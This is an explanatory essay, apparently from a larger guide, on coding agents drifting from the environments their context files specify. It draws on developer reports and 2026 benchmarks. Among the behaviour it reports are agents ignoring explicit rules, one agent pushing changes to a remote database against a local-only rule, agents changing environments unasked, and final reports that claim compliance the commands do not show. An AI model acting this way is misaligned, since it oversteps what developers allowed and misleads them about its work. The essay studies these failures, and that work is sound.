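# Why coding agents drift from the environments they are told to use

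## What does it mean for a coding agent to leave its specified environment?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it treats the task as done. Developers use these agents through programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Cline. Many developers also tell the agent where and how to run commands, such as inside a container, through a project's own script, or with only one package manager. These instructions define the specified environment. Agents often run commands some other way that gets the task done. This is environment drift if the agent had instructions to do otherwise and could have followed them.

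Drift rarely looks like a failure while it happens. The command runs, output comes back and the agent carries on.

### The loop and the places where commands run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex CLI runs. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, first assembles a prompt from the tool definitions, the project's standing instructions, a note on the current directory and shell, and finally the user's request. The model replies with either a closing message or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If it replies with a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, which may take hundreds of rounds. Each round makes the prompt longer, but the model can only process a limited amount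 of text at one time, called its context window. When the prompt nears that limit, the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, a step called compaction.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. It adds that the agent can run any command the developer could run in that terminal. In most setups, the wording of a command therefore determines which environment the agent uses.

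The host is the developer's own machine. A container is an isolated set of files, programs and settings in which a project's commands run the same way on any machine. It is an ordinary process on the host, as Docker's *What is a container?* explains, but it has its own filesystem, so it uses its own copy of Python or Node.js rather than the host's. To run a command in a container that has already started, the developer types `docker compose exec`, followed by the service name and the command. For example, `docker compose exec app pytest` runs pytest, a common test runner for Python, in the container of a service named "app", while `pytest` alone runs it on the host.

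Virtual environments and wrappers are lighter arrangements that serve a similar purpose. The Python documentation's *Virtual Environments and Packages* defines a virtual environment as a self-contained directory that holds a particular Python version and a set of packages. Activating it makes `python` refer to that copy, but only in the shell session where it was activated. A wrapper is a command or script that the agent must use in place of a plain tool, such as `uv run python` instead of `python`. The tool uv manages Python projects and keeps each project's packages separate from the surrounding shell. Its developer, Astral, warns that a plain `python` command that needs the project will fail, whereas `uv run` first brings the project's environment up to date and then runs the command in it.

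Developers usually write such rules in a context file, which holds standing project instructions that the scaffold gives the model. Claude Code has its own format, CLAUDE.md, while many other scaffolds share AGENTS.md. The maintainers of AGENTS.md count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Their sample file opens with commands, including `pnpm install` to install dependencies and `pnpm test` to run the tests.

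That sample is typical. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sorted the contents of 3,387 instruction files by topic. They found build, run or install instructions in 87.1% of the AGENTS.md files and 71.2% of the CLAUDE.md files, and test commands in 79.5% and 62.1% respectively. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, labelled a sample of 332 files by hand and found that 75.9% covered testing, 63.0% building and running, and 38.9% configuration and environment set-up. These counts show that commands are common in context files, but not how many developers require those commands to be run in a particular environment. Even the 38.9% is only a rough indication, because that category also includes advice on configuring the production system.

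A context file is text in a prompt. Anthropic calls CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and directs developers who need a guarantee to hooks, code that the scaffold runs automatically before or after an agent's command. The text does seem to affect what agents do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never when it did not.

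### Three conditions

A coding agent has drifted from its environment only if it was told to use that environment, could have done so, and ran the command another way.

An agent has drifted from its specified environment only if the instruction reached the model. By default, Claude Code reads a project's AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. Anthropic notes that a private CLAUDE.local.md counts too, so a developer who adds one for personal notes switches off the shared AGENTS.md in their own sessions. If the agent then runs plain `pytest`, it has made an honest mistake, because it never received the rule against doing so. The developer will find this hard to tell from drift without checking which files the scaffold loaded. It still counts as drift if the model received the rule and later lost it, for instance through compaction.

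Context files can also conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from repositories that keep more than one context file format, and in 16.1% of the pairs an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed. Half of the 386 pairs concerned different parts of a repository, so some of these differences are probably deliberate. In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md specifies Biome, so an agent that has read both files and uses either tool has hardly drifted.

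An agent's first attempt to use the specified environment may well fail, so whether it could have complied depends on what it could have done next. For example, `docker compose exec` fails if the container isn't running. If the agent could start the container with one more command but runs its work on the host instead, it has drifted. If the machine doesn't have Docker, working on the host isn't drift, though the agent should mention that Docker is missing.

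The third condition concerns the command, not its result, so running the tests on the host is drift even if every test would have come out the same in the container. Developers do set rules about how an agent works, regardless of the result. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such rules, includes environment as one of ten categories drawn from real requests to coding agents. But a rule applies only to the commands its wording covers, so an instruction about tests leaves the agent free to run `git status` on the host.

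An agent that finds the container broken, asks whether it may test on the host and gets a yes has not drifted either. The permission prompts of a scaffold are a weaker thing than that. In Claude Code's manual mode the developer approves shell commands before they run, but someone who clicks "yes" to `pytest` as the twentieth prompt of the morning has not knowingly released the agent from the rule. And manual mode is no longer the usual starting point. Recent versions begin interactive terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where, according to Anthropic, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. A test run in the wrong place is unlikely to strike it as risky. (Escape from an enforced boundary, such as a sandbox, is a separate subject, because there a technical barrier and not just an instruction stands in the agent's way.)

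A typical complaint comes from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Getting Cursor to only every call CLI Commands within Docker Environment*, Daniel_Welsh is building an application entirely in Docker containers and has written several rules telling the agent so. But the agent keeps calling npm, a package manager for JavaScript, on the local machine, sometimes in a chat where the problem has already come up. The agent could have complied by prefixing the calls with `docker exec`, which would have run them in the container. As is often the case with real reports, the post doesn't make clear whether Cursor loaded the rules every time, so the first condition is likely but not certain.

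### A worked example

Suppose a web application's container has Python 3.10 and the developer's host has Python 3.12. The application's context file lists the command `docker compose exec app pytest` under the heading for tests. The developer asks the agent to make the application read its settings from a TOML file. The agent writes a function that imports `tomllib`, adds a few tests, and runs `pytest` to check its work.

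The Python documentation lists tomllib, which reads TOML files, as a new standard library module in version 3.11, released in October 2022. The import therefore succeeds on the host, the tests pass, and the agent reports that the task is complete. In the container, the same import stops with a "module not found" error, and every test that needs the new function fails.

Nothing about this run looks wrong from within the agent's loop. Pytest prints the Python version at the top of its output by default, but "3.12" is not an error message, and the lines below it show that the tests passed. If the agent had used the command from the context file, the error would have appeared in its next prompt. The agent could then have switched to tomli, a separate package that does the same job on Python 3.10, or asked the developer whether to upgrade the container. An upgrade may be due, since the release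 schedule in the Python Enhancement Proposals provides for security fixes to 3.10 only until about October 2026. That decision belongs to the developer, who can't tell from a test run on the host that there is one to make.

False test results are the most direct harm, and the agent's loop makes them worse. In an ordinary session, the agent stops when it judges that it has finished and hands back something it believes works, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* puts it. A false pass therefore ends the work when a correct result would have kept the agent going. Correct code can also fail its tests. If the application's database is reachable only from the container, the tests fail on the host, and the agent may try to fix code that already works.

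Packages end up in the wrong place in a similar way. Suppose the host lacks a library that the tests need. The agent reads the error, runs `pip install` and tries again. Pip installs packages into whichever Python environment it runs in, here the host's, so the container doesn't get the library. The install may also replace a version that other projects sharing the host's installation depend on. In an example from the Python documentation, upgrading the requests library to version 2.7.0 removes version 2.6.0. If the agent then records the project's dependencies with `pip freeze`, it lists the host's packages. Developers normally commit that list to version control, so the rest of the team gets it too.

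Finally, other people may be unable to repeat work that the agent did on the host instead of in the container. A container starts from an image, a package of files that never changes after it is built, and Docker points out that all containers from one image start with exactly the same files. The files on a host can change at any time. A colleague who wants to reproduce the agent's passing tests would need to know what was on the host when they ran, and the trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results, may well not include this. Even in a container, a package that the agent installs by hand disappears when the container is deleted, so a lasting change belongs in the recipe for the image.

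Drift often causes none of these problems. If the settings file had been in JSON, which both Python versions can read, the two test runs would probably have given the same result and nobody would have noticed the difference in versions. Measuring how common drift is therefore requires checking the commands that agents ran, because the finished code may show no trace of it.

### Five candidate explanations

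The agent in the example had the right command in its prompt and ran a different one. There are five candidate explanations, and more than one may hold at once:

- Plain `pytest` may be a default habit, the thing a model does when no instruction on the point is given, which it picked up in training and which persists when an instruction is present.
- Training may have used an outcome reward, a signal that depends only on the final result, such as whether the tests pass, so that the model learned to finish tasks by whatever route works.
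- The instruction may have faded behind a long stretch of later text, or dropped out in compaction, by the time the agent came to run the tests.
- The model may rank project instructions low in its instruction hierarchy, the ordering that settles which source prevails when two of them conflict, and so give more weight to the user's request for a working feature.
- The tools and the setup may favour the host, for instance because the scaffold's shell opens there and the shortest command that works is the wrong one.

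## What cases have developers documented?

Most accounts of environment drift come from forum threads, issue trackers and blog posts by developers who wanted to stop it. In *How To Use Claude Code Hooks To Enforce The Right CLI*, Pocock says one of the most common questions he gets about Claude Code is how to make it use pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, instead of npm, or a project's wrapper script instead of plain `npx`. Few of these accounts include a transcript. Some don't count as drift because the agent never received the rule or couldn't have followed it.

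The timing of a wrong command gives some evidence about its cause. If an agent breaks a rule with its first command, a long session can't be the reason. If it breaks the rule after following it for an hour, the rule had probably reached the model, and it remains to find out what, if anything, changed.

### At the first command

Daniel_Welsh, the Cursor user whose agent kept calling npm on the host of an all-Docker project, wrote rules that were meant to start every new chat. The agent still made the mistake in new chats, and he lost a lot of time reminding it that the server runs in a container. He doesn't say how far into a chat the first wrong call came. But a new chat has no long history to distract the agent from the rules, so his case suggests that the agent was following a habit, gave the rules low priority, or didn't load them.

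The PHP framework Laravel has a wrapper called Sail that passes commands to the project's Docker containers. According to *Making Cursor IDE AI Agents Use Sail Instead of PHP or Composer*, Cursor's agents often run `php artisan` (Laravel's command-line tool) or `composer install` (which installs PHP packages) directly on the host, even when the developer has told them to use Sail. The commands can then fail because the host's PHP lacks an extension the project needs.

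Some Sail projects may also have contained an instruction to run commands without Sail. Laravel Boost, a package that writes guidelines for coding agents, used to recommend plain `php artisan test`. In November 2025, project member pushpak1300 submitted a change that makes it recommend `vendor/bin/sail artisan test` where the developer has selected Sail. Before that change, an agent that ran `php artisan` in such a project could have been following one instruction while breaking another.

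In mid-2025, Claude Code was also running plain `python` in projects where CLAUDE.md included an instruction to always use uv. On a machine without a system-wide `python` command, this fails with "command not found". The error is less harmful than a false pass, but each one wastes an iteration of the agent's loop.

Some rules seem aimed at a particular habit. The code editor VS Code is written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type checks, which a compiler turns into ordinary JavaScript. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) reprints part of the project's instruction file for coding agents. Under the heading "Validating TypeScript changes", the maintainers tell agents to check the output of a build task for compilation errors before running any script, and add, "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files".

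The build task watches the source files and compiles changes automatically. Running `npm run compile` bypasses it and may recompile the whole project unnecessarily. But in many other TypeScript projects, a command like this is a sensible way to check for type errors, and an agent could guess it without reading any files. The maintainers probably forbade the command because they had seen agents try it or expected them to.

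Sharma's account of an agent breaking the rule is an illustrative scenario, not a recorded run. To prepare it, Sharma asked an agent how it would handle typical tasks, and in several of these conversations the agent didn't reliably acknowledge or apply the relevant instructions. A developer describes a similar habit in *Python Terminal Commands*, a July 2025 bug report about Cursor 1.2.2, complaining that models run `npm run build` just to check that the code compiles.

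### After an error

An agent could also start in the specified environment, hit an error, and continue in a different one. If training had taught models to finish tasks by whatever route works, we would expect to see the effect in cases like this. These cases are hard to document because a report has to include the failed command, the next command, and enough detail about the machine to show that the agent could have repaired the environment. User reports seldom include all of that.

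The nearest case comes from *How to instruct agents to run commands inside docker container*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The developer keeps most projects in Docker, but the agent wanted to run commands locally. When the developer told it to use Docker, it started the container and then failed to run the command inside. The developer quotes neither the error nor the agent's next step, so the agent may have gone back to the host or simply stopped. (Opening the project inside the container solved the problem.)

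*Terminal commands in Agent* describes another Cursor agent, which did not drift from the specified command when that command failed. Sail commands produced the message "Docker is not running" in the agent's terminal, although they worked in the developer's own. The agent asked the developer to run `./vendor/bin/sail artisan migrate` by hand, which was inconvenient.

In some cases the agent is unable to comply. *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker* describes a web application whose tests need a MySQL database in a Docker container. Each time the agent ran the tests, it reported that there was "no local MySQL". The same command worked whenever the developer pasted it into a normal terminal, and changing the agent's terminal settings didn't help. *Python Terminal Commands* describes a less visible problem. The agent could activate the project's virtual environment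 and still not get the right Python, apparently because Cursor's own program file interfered with the terminal. Anyone looking only at the output could easily have blamed the agent for skipping the activation.

The most detailed trace of an agent's reaction to an error is in aathan's *Forcing agents to use venv*. The agent was investigating why a program loaded the same machine-learning model four times. It wrote a short test and ran it with `python3`, which used the host's Python, and the test stopped because a library was missing. The agent noted that the module "isn't installed in the global Python" and read the library's source code instead, without ever trying the project's virtual environment. According to aathan, agents do this consistently.

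This wasn't drift either, since aathan had not yet written a rule and was asking where to put one. The trace is still useful because the agent had correctly identified the Python it was using but didn't look for another. It is also some evidence against the idea that agents will do anything to make a command work, since this one gave up on the test when the fix was a different path to Python. A supporter of the outcome-reward explanation could reply that the agent could finish its task without the test, so a model trained to finish had no particular reason to get the test running.

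### After a period of compliance

In the third pattern, an agent follows the rule for a while and then stops. *Solving the Issue of Claude Code Running npm install in pnpm Projects* reports that a line in CLAUDE.md telling Claude Code to use pnpm works in most cases, but the agent occasionally produces a different command when the context gets long. Running `npm install` in a pnpm project creates a second lockfile (a file that records the exact version of every package), which can conflict with the first. Pocock likewise finds that such a line "works most of the time".

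An agent can break a rule late in a long session even if it hasn't started to forget it, because each relevant command is another chance to slip. Suppose an agent follows a rule 98% of the time, independently at each command, throughout a session. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, in a session with five relevant commands, and about 64% in a session with fifty. The developer would see an agent that behaves well in short sessions and misbehaves in long ones, although its chance of slipping at each command never changed. To tell whether the agent forgets the rule as the session grows, we would need the rate of slips per command early and late in the session, which a forum post won't contain.

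Daniel_Welsh's agent sometimes went back to running npm on the host within a single chat. His complaint suggests he had already corrected it in that chat. If so, the correction was much more recent than the original rules, and distance from the rules would be a weaker explanation unless the chat was very long.

Compliance can also drop from one week to the next. In *How to Make Claude Code Follow Hook Instructions*, Spence describes a hook he had used for months to add an instruction to every prompt. The instruction tells Claude Code to go through its skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) and activate the relevant ones before starting. In Spence's tests, the hook had raised the activation rate from about 50% to between 84% and 100%. In March 2026, Claude Code began to skip this step. Spence's session logs show him asking about it on March 17 and 19, and twice on March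 20.

Spence's case is about skills rather than where commands run, but it helps distinguish two explanations that user reports usually mix up, an instruction getting lost in a long session and a change in the model or service. Each prompt included the instruction, so it can hardly have got lost. The behavior changed on a particular date, and Spence found other users on the Claude Code issue tracker complaining of degraded performance from about March 17. A change in the model or service would fit that, although he has no direct evidence of one. Repeating the rule in CLAUDE.md helped, but the agent still lapsed occasionally.

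He also lists two earlier issues from the same tracker, #18660, "Instructions are read but not followed", and #27032. The second, chrispicht's *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start*, concerns Claude Opus 4.6. The user's CLAUDE.md files required Claude Code to ask permission before launching several agents in parallel and to save all plan files in `docs/plans/` in the repository. Claude Code read and acknowledged the files when the session began. On entering plan mode, where it prepares a plan before changing code, it launched three agents at once without asking. The user rejected two of them, but all three had already started and used about 27,000 tokens between them. Claude Code also saved its plan outside the repository.

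The file was misplaced because the scaffold's own plan-mode prompt suggested that folder, and the model followed it over the other instruction it had about where to write. chrispicht also blames the built-in prompts for the parallel agents, but quotes no competing instruction there, so that part of the diagnosis is a guess. Neither violation involved running a command in the wrong environment, but a scaffold that recommends a particular shell command could cause environment drift in the same way.

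blooming, in *Cursor Agent Knowingly Ignored Global Rules*, reports a more serious violation, from early 2026. Supabase is a database platform whose command-line tool can work with a local copy or with the live database. blooming's rule was to call the tool as `npx supabase`, to work only locally, and to push nothing to remote or production databases. GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote a plan, blooming looked it over, and GPT-5.2 Codex carried it out in Cursor 2.4.23. In doing so it ran `npx supabase db push`, which connected to the remote database and applied changes to it. The agent's closing summary reported the command, described it as a violation of the "local-only" rule and advised blooming to check the database.

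blooming concluded that the agent hadn't looked over the rules before starting. The report gives some reason to doubt that. The command has the required `npx` in front, though this is also a common way to call the tool, and the agent could cite the rule in its summary. At least by then, the rule was in the context window. So the model probably had the instruction when it ran the command and gave it too little weight, or checked its work against the rule only afterwards. The report doesn't reproduce the plan, which may already have included the push. Nor does it show whether the agent had worked on the local database first, so its place among the three patterns is uncertain.

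A reply on Cursor's forum lists possible causes of drift: random variation, long chats, too many rules, conflicting rules, too many strict commands, and prohibitions that name something common in the training data. Almost any case would fit at least one of them.

### Rules that never arrived, and successes nobody posts

When Claude Code ignores an instruction, the usual cause is that the file containing it didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file, according to Anthropic's *Debug your config*. Most users who complain don't show that they have ruled out these causes.

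In *AGENTS.md not read in worktree agents*, Kyle tested whether a Cursor agent reads AGENTS.md when it runs in a worktree, an additional working copy of a repository. Kyle added a line to the file asking for a quirky greeting, started a worktree agent with Codex 5.3 and found that it hadn't read the file. Cursor was already tracking the bug. Sub-agents, which handle part of a task for the main agent, can also miss instructions. When a user of GitHub's Copilot CLI had four built-in sub-agents asked how they would run a Python script, only one answered `uv run python`, as the user's instructions required.

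A greeting isn't a perfect test, though. In *Codex not processing root level Agent.md*, a developer's instructions included running `pnpm install` at the start and talking like a pirate, and Codex did neither. The developer had named the file Agent.md. Once the file had the documented name, AGENTS.md, Codex followed the project instructions but still didn't talk like a pirate. A developer who checked only for pirate talk would have thought the renamed file wasn't loading. The cause of the original failure isn't entirely clear, because the log showed Codex opening Agent.md, and another user reported that Codex obeyed a file with that name.

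Complete session records would settle some of these questions, but not all. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* and could not determine the cause of 26.85% of the breakdowns they found. They counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to in the chat, so their figures omit cases where the developer quietly reran the tests in the container. Forum posts are even more selective, because developers have to be annoyed enough to write them. They also go out of date quickly, as newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Many posts don't name a model.

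Developers rarely have a reason to post about agents that use the right environment, but Thriddle described one in *local AI guidelines*. Thriddle runs a Laravel project through Lando, another wrapper for Docker containers, and wrote a guideline and a skill telling GitHub Copilot to use it. Copilot ran `lando artisan` as instructed, even though AGENTS.md still contained plain `php artisan`. The host had no PHP, Composer or Node.js installed, which may have helped, because `php artisan` would have failed there. Thriddle mentioned this only because a second developer, who didn't use Lando, was about to join the project.

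## How often do agents break instructions about tools and environments?

Four studies from 2026 give some figures on how often agents break rules, which forum posts can't show. In three of the studies, agents broke between about one seventh and two thirds of the explicit rules they were given, depending on the model and the rules. The fourth counted unrequested changes to the environment. None of the four measured how often an agent works on the host when its instructions require a container.

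### Rules in the developer's request

Zhu and colleagues built their benchmark, ANCHOR, from 358 programming tasks in 23 repositories, each based on a real GitHub issue. They sorted the demands that developers make of coding agents into 78 types. A language model picked the types that suited each task and wrote specific rules, such as running pytest with a certain timeout or keeping all changes within one directory. This produced 2,836 single rules, about eight per task. Another 600 checks concern relations between rules, such as whether the agent reproduced a bug before starting to fix it. Five engineers reviewed the rules for 50 of the tasks and judged 94% of them feasible and 96% realistic.

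The agent receives a short task description followed by a list of rules in a single request, so it should notice the rules more easily than it would a line in a long context file.

Zhu and colleagues checked compliance by examining the agent's trajectory as well as its finished code. For some rules, a program searched the trajectory for a required command or a forbidden flag. A language model judged the rest, and on a sample of 480 checks, its verdicts matched the majority view of five engineers 89.4% of the time.

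The 19 configurations tested each paired a model with one of two open-source scaffolds, Cline or OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline did best, following 70.1% of the single rules and passing 63.7% of the checks on relations, but it passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. Among the weakest results, GPT-5.4-Mini in Cline followed 32.4% of the single rules, though it did much better in OpenCode, and Qwen-3.5-Flash in OpenCode passed every check on 1.0% of tasks.

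The 19.0% figure is a little too harsh. Some tasks deliberately include two conflicting rules and state which matters more. An agent that correctly breaks the less important rule still fails the check for it, so it can't get a full pass. A summary in the wrong tone also counts against an agent as much as a broken programming interface.

Many of the failures occurred on tasks where the code worked. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of the tasks. On at least 24.6% of all tasks, its code worked but it failed one or more checks. That minimum assumes it solved every task on which it passed all the checks. A developer who only ran the finished code would have noticed nothing wrong with many of these.

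Adding the rules hardly affected how many tasks the agents solved. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.3% without them, and across 14 configurations the success rate rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points when they were added. The rules may still have been hard to follow, since an agent can also keep its success rate by ignoring them. Configurations that solved more tasks generally followed more rules too, so the results don't suggest that models get better at finishing tasks by ignoring rules.

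### What the environment score covers

Zhu and colleagues also give average compliance for each of their ten categories. These averages cover 14 configurations and leave out Claude Opus 4.8.

| Category | Rules | Average compliance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 49 | 72.4% | Add no third-party packages |
| Security and dangerous operations | 49 | 68.7% | Don't use `sudo` |
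| Scope of changes | 518 | 66.6% | Change at most three files |
| Code style | 223 | 65.7% | Use snake_case for Python variables |
| Implementation | 283 | 63.9% | Catch specific exceptions |
| Environment | 70 | 63.2% | Leave the global npm configuration alone |
| Testing | 530 | 56.6% | Add a test that reproduces the bug |
| Tool execution | 371 | 55.7% | Search with `rg` rather than `grep` |
| Workflow | 512 | 50.1% | Reproduce the bug before fixing it |
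| Reporting | 231 | 41.0% | Include command output as evidence |

The 63.2% for environment rules is based on 70 rules. Of these, 30 concern the versions and platforms on which the code must work, 28 the files an agent may write outside the repository, and 12 the system's own settings. None of the category's six types is about where the agent runs its commands, so a developer can't use the figure to estimate how often agents follow an instruction to work in a container. The category is also small, and Zhu and colleagues warn against ranking the smaller categories by their scores.

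The tool execution category comes closer. A rule to search with `rg` rather than `grep` has the same form as a rule to use `uv run python` rather than `python`, and in both cases the agent probably has a strong habit of using the forbidden tool. The category includes 44 rules about preferring one tool to another and 110 about flags that a command must or must not have. But the largest group, with 159 rules, requires the agent to verify its results, for example by rerunning a command after an edit. Zhu and colleagues publish only the category's average compliance, 55.7%, so compliance with the 44 rules about tool choice could be well above or below that.

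Reporting has the lowest score, 41.0%, but most of its 231 rules (128) concern language and tone, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding emojis, rather than honesty. Another 53 require the agent to include command output as evidence, and these are highly relevant to environment drift.

If the agent in the earlier `tomllib` example reports only that all tests pass, the developer has no reason to look further, and the mistake may reach production. If the report includes the command and its output, the developer can see in a few seconds that `docker compose exec` is missing and that the Python version is wrong. blooming learned from their agent's own summary that it had pushed changes to a remote database against the rules.

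An agent's final report can also be wrong about whether it followed the rules. The engineers reviewed 480 checks and disagreed with the model judge on about 51. In about ten of those, the agent had acknowledged a rule in its final report without acting on it, and the judge had been too lenient. These cases suggest that a developer should look for the command itself rather than a sentence about following the rules, although they can't give a rate for all reports because they come only from the disagreements.

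### Why the agents failed, according to a model

Zhu and colleagues had a language model assign one cause to each of 20,726 failed checks from the same 14 configurations:

- **Not perceived (38.2%):** the agent made no visible attempt to follow the rule.
- **Deprioritized (21.9%):** it understood the rule but put another goal first, such as getting the code to work.
- **Partial compliance (14.5%):** it followed the rule in some places or up to a point.
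- **Scaffold interference (6.9%):** the scaffold got in the way, for instance by cutting the rule from the context or giving a conflicting instruction.
- **Limited capability (5.2%):** it tried to comply and lacked the skill.

The remaining 13% or so are rules that the agent misunderstood.

Zhu and colleagues warn that a model inferred these labels afterwards, from the text of each rule and the judge's reasoning. The labels aren't observations of what happened inside the agent, and no experiment tested them. They therefore don't establish why agents drift, although "not perceived" sounds like an instruction lost in a long context and "deprioritized" sounds like the effect of training on outcome rewards.

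An agent that reads a rule and disregards it without comment is labelled "not perceived", the same as an agent that never noticed the rule, because neither makes a visible attempt to follow it. An agent that types `pytest` out of habit would probably get that label too, because the scheme has no label for habits. The 6.9% for scaffolds has a similar weakness because it covers only interference that the labelling model could recognise. A scaffold's prompts and tools may also affect whether an agent notices a rule at all.

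So the labels can't show which explanation is right, but they make it rather unlikely that the main cause of broken rules in general is agents trying to comply and not being able to.

### When every check must pass

ANCHOR's rules all come from a single request, but in everyday use an agent also has to follow a context file, a system prompt and tool descriptions. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on rules from all of these sources together. It has 217 tasks in 34 environments, and the agents worked in the Claude Code, Kilo or Droid scaffold.

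To write the checks, Ding and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then wrote yes-or-no questions from recordings of these runs, and human reviewers helped check the questions. The benchmark has 7,098 questions, an average of 32.7 per task. Three language models, including GPT-5.1, judged the tested agents, and the published scores average their verdicts.

The eight tested models passed between 79.8% and 85.6% of the checks, but they passed every check on only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result on both measures, and Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the worst.

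Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate here is higher than the 70.1% of single rules that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 followed in ANCHOR, probably because the two benchmarks contain different rules. An average pass rate depends heavily on how many easy checks a benchmark includes, so neither figure measures how often agents obey instructions in general.

The gap between single checks and full passes also gives some information about how failures are distributed. Suppose that a model passes each check with a probability of 85.6%, and that the checks are independent. Its chance of passing all 32.7 would be

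0.856³²·⁷ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 28.1%. Its failures must therefore cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others. It failed 14.4% of checks, which is about 4.7 per task if all the checks apply. Since more than a quarter of the tasks had no failures, the others must have had about 6.5 each.

Part of the gap arises because the number of applicable checks varies from run to run. Ding and colleagues leave out checks that don't apply, such as a check on the format of commit messages when the agent never commits. With only eight applicable checks, a model would pass them all 29% of the time even if its failures were independent. But the median task has 34 checks before any are left out, so this variation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

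If drift follows the same pattern, a single command on the host is a reason to go through the rest of that session. It also means that a week of clean sessions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the failures may all arrive together in the next one. (The earlier example of an agent that slips on 2% of its commands assumed independent slips, which made the arithmetic easy but may not be realistic.)

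### Rules in real repositories

Benchmark tasks are partly artificial, and agents might do better or worse on real projects. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected data from real repositories: 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They knew which version of the context file was in force for each commit.

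A language model extracted the instructions from the context files and kept those that could be checked from the changed files. Another model wrote several small programs to check each instruction. Voria and colleagues accepted a program only if it passed at least two test cases and largely agreed with another, independently written program. They then ran the accepted programs on the commits that touched the relevant kinds of file, which gave them results for 2,053 instructions.

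On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few instructions were near that average. For 54.4% of instructions, agents complied in every applicable commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none, leaving only 8.3% in between.

Some of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so they could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five applicable commits, Voria and colleagues still found 86.2% at one extreme or the other. If agents had a 60% chance of following any instruction at each commit, then over five commits they would follow about 8% of instructions every time and about 1% never.

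This suggests that an agent's compliance depends mostly on the instruction and not on luck. A rule that the agent has broken three times probably needs different wording or a technical check, and repeating it may not help.

But the checking programs could have exaggerated the split. One of the researchers checked 94 of the accepted programs and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. A common error was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A program with that error will report a violation in commit after commit, and the instruction will appear among the 37.3% that agents never follow. Other programs reported compliance when they found nothing to check. The researchers tried to filter out these cases, but any that remained would raise the scores.

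The programs also read whole files rather than only the lines an agent changed. An agent may therefore get credit for a naming convention that the file already followed.

A more basic difficulty in measuring environment drift is that a commit contains only the files the agent changed. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that checks code for likely errors and poor style), but if the linter finds nothing to fix, the commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. Voria and colleagues had to exclude instructions like this. Of 767 clear and practicable instructions about building and running the project, only 189 could be checked from files.

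An instruction to run the tests in a container has the same problem, since the commit doesn't record which command the agent used. The method would catch drift only when the drift changes a file that the agent then commits, such as a lockfile or a list of dependencies. The method would miss most drift, and the 59.8% mainly measures how well agents follow rules about code, tests and documentation.

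### Changes that nobody requested

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents damaged the "integrity" of their environment in up to 53% of cases. This figure does not necessarily measure drift, such as installing packages on the wrong machine.

An agent violates environment integrity if it changes the environment or the state of the repository in a way the task doesn't need, such as by installing a package, switching to another Python interpreter, creating a new virtual environment, changing an environment variable or reverting a Git commit. Running a command in the wrong place doesn't count unless it changes something there.

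The example requests in the paper also contain no instruction about the environment, so an agent that installs a package in response to one of them hasn't drifted. Each request is a single sentence, such as one asking the agent to test a certain function in a certain file, and the requests average fewer than 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

The 53% is also the highest of many results. It comes from OpenHands, an open-source agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 tasks that asked it to run or test a function. The rate was 39% for running the function and 67% for testing it. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 28% on the same 200 tasks. Several other combinations of agent and model stayed below 5%, and the lowest rate was 0.5%, for GPT-5 in a scaffold called Agno.

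A language model decided which runs contained a violation, and there is reason to doubt its decisions. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 200 sampled runs, but violations were rare in that sample, so a judge that never reported any would also have agreed with them most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With 15 disagreements and few violations, a kappa below zero means that the model and the majority of annotators never flagged the same run.

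Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of violations, which can lower it. Their sample also covers every kind of task, while violations seem much more frequent when agents run and test code, so the judge may be better on those tasks than the sample suggests. Still, there is little human confirmation of the exact 53% figure.

The study's examples do show fairly clearly that some agents change an environment without being asked to. In one run, an agent asked to complete a single function did so, then installed a package, installed the repository itself, edited a test file, and made and reverted commits. An agent that does this when nobody has mentioned the environment may well do it when a context file says where packages belong. We can't tell from these tasks how much such an instruction would reduce the rate.

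### The missing rate

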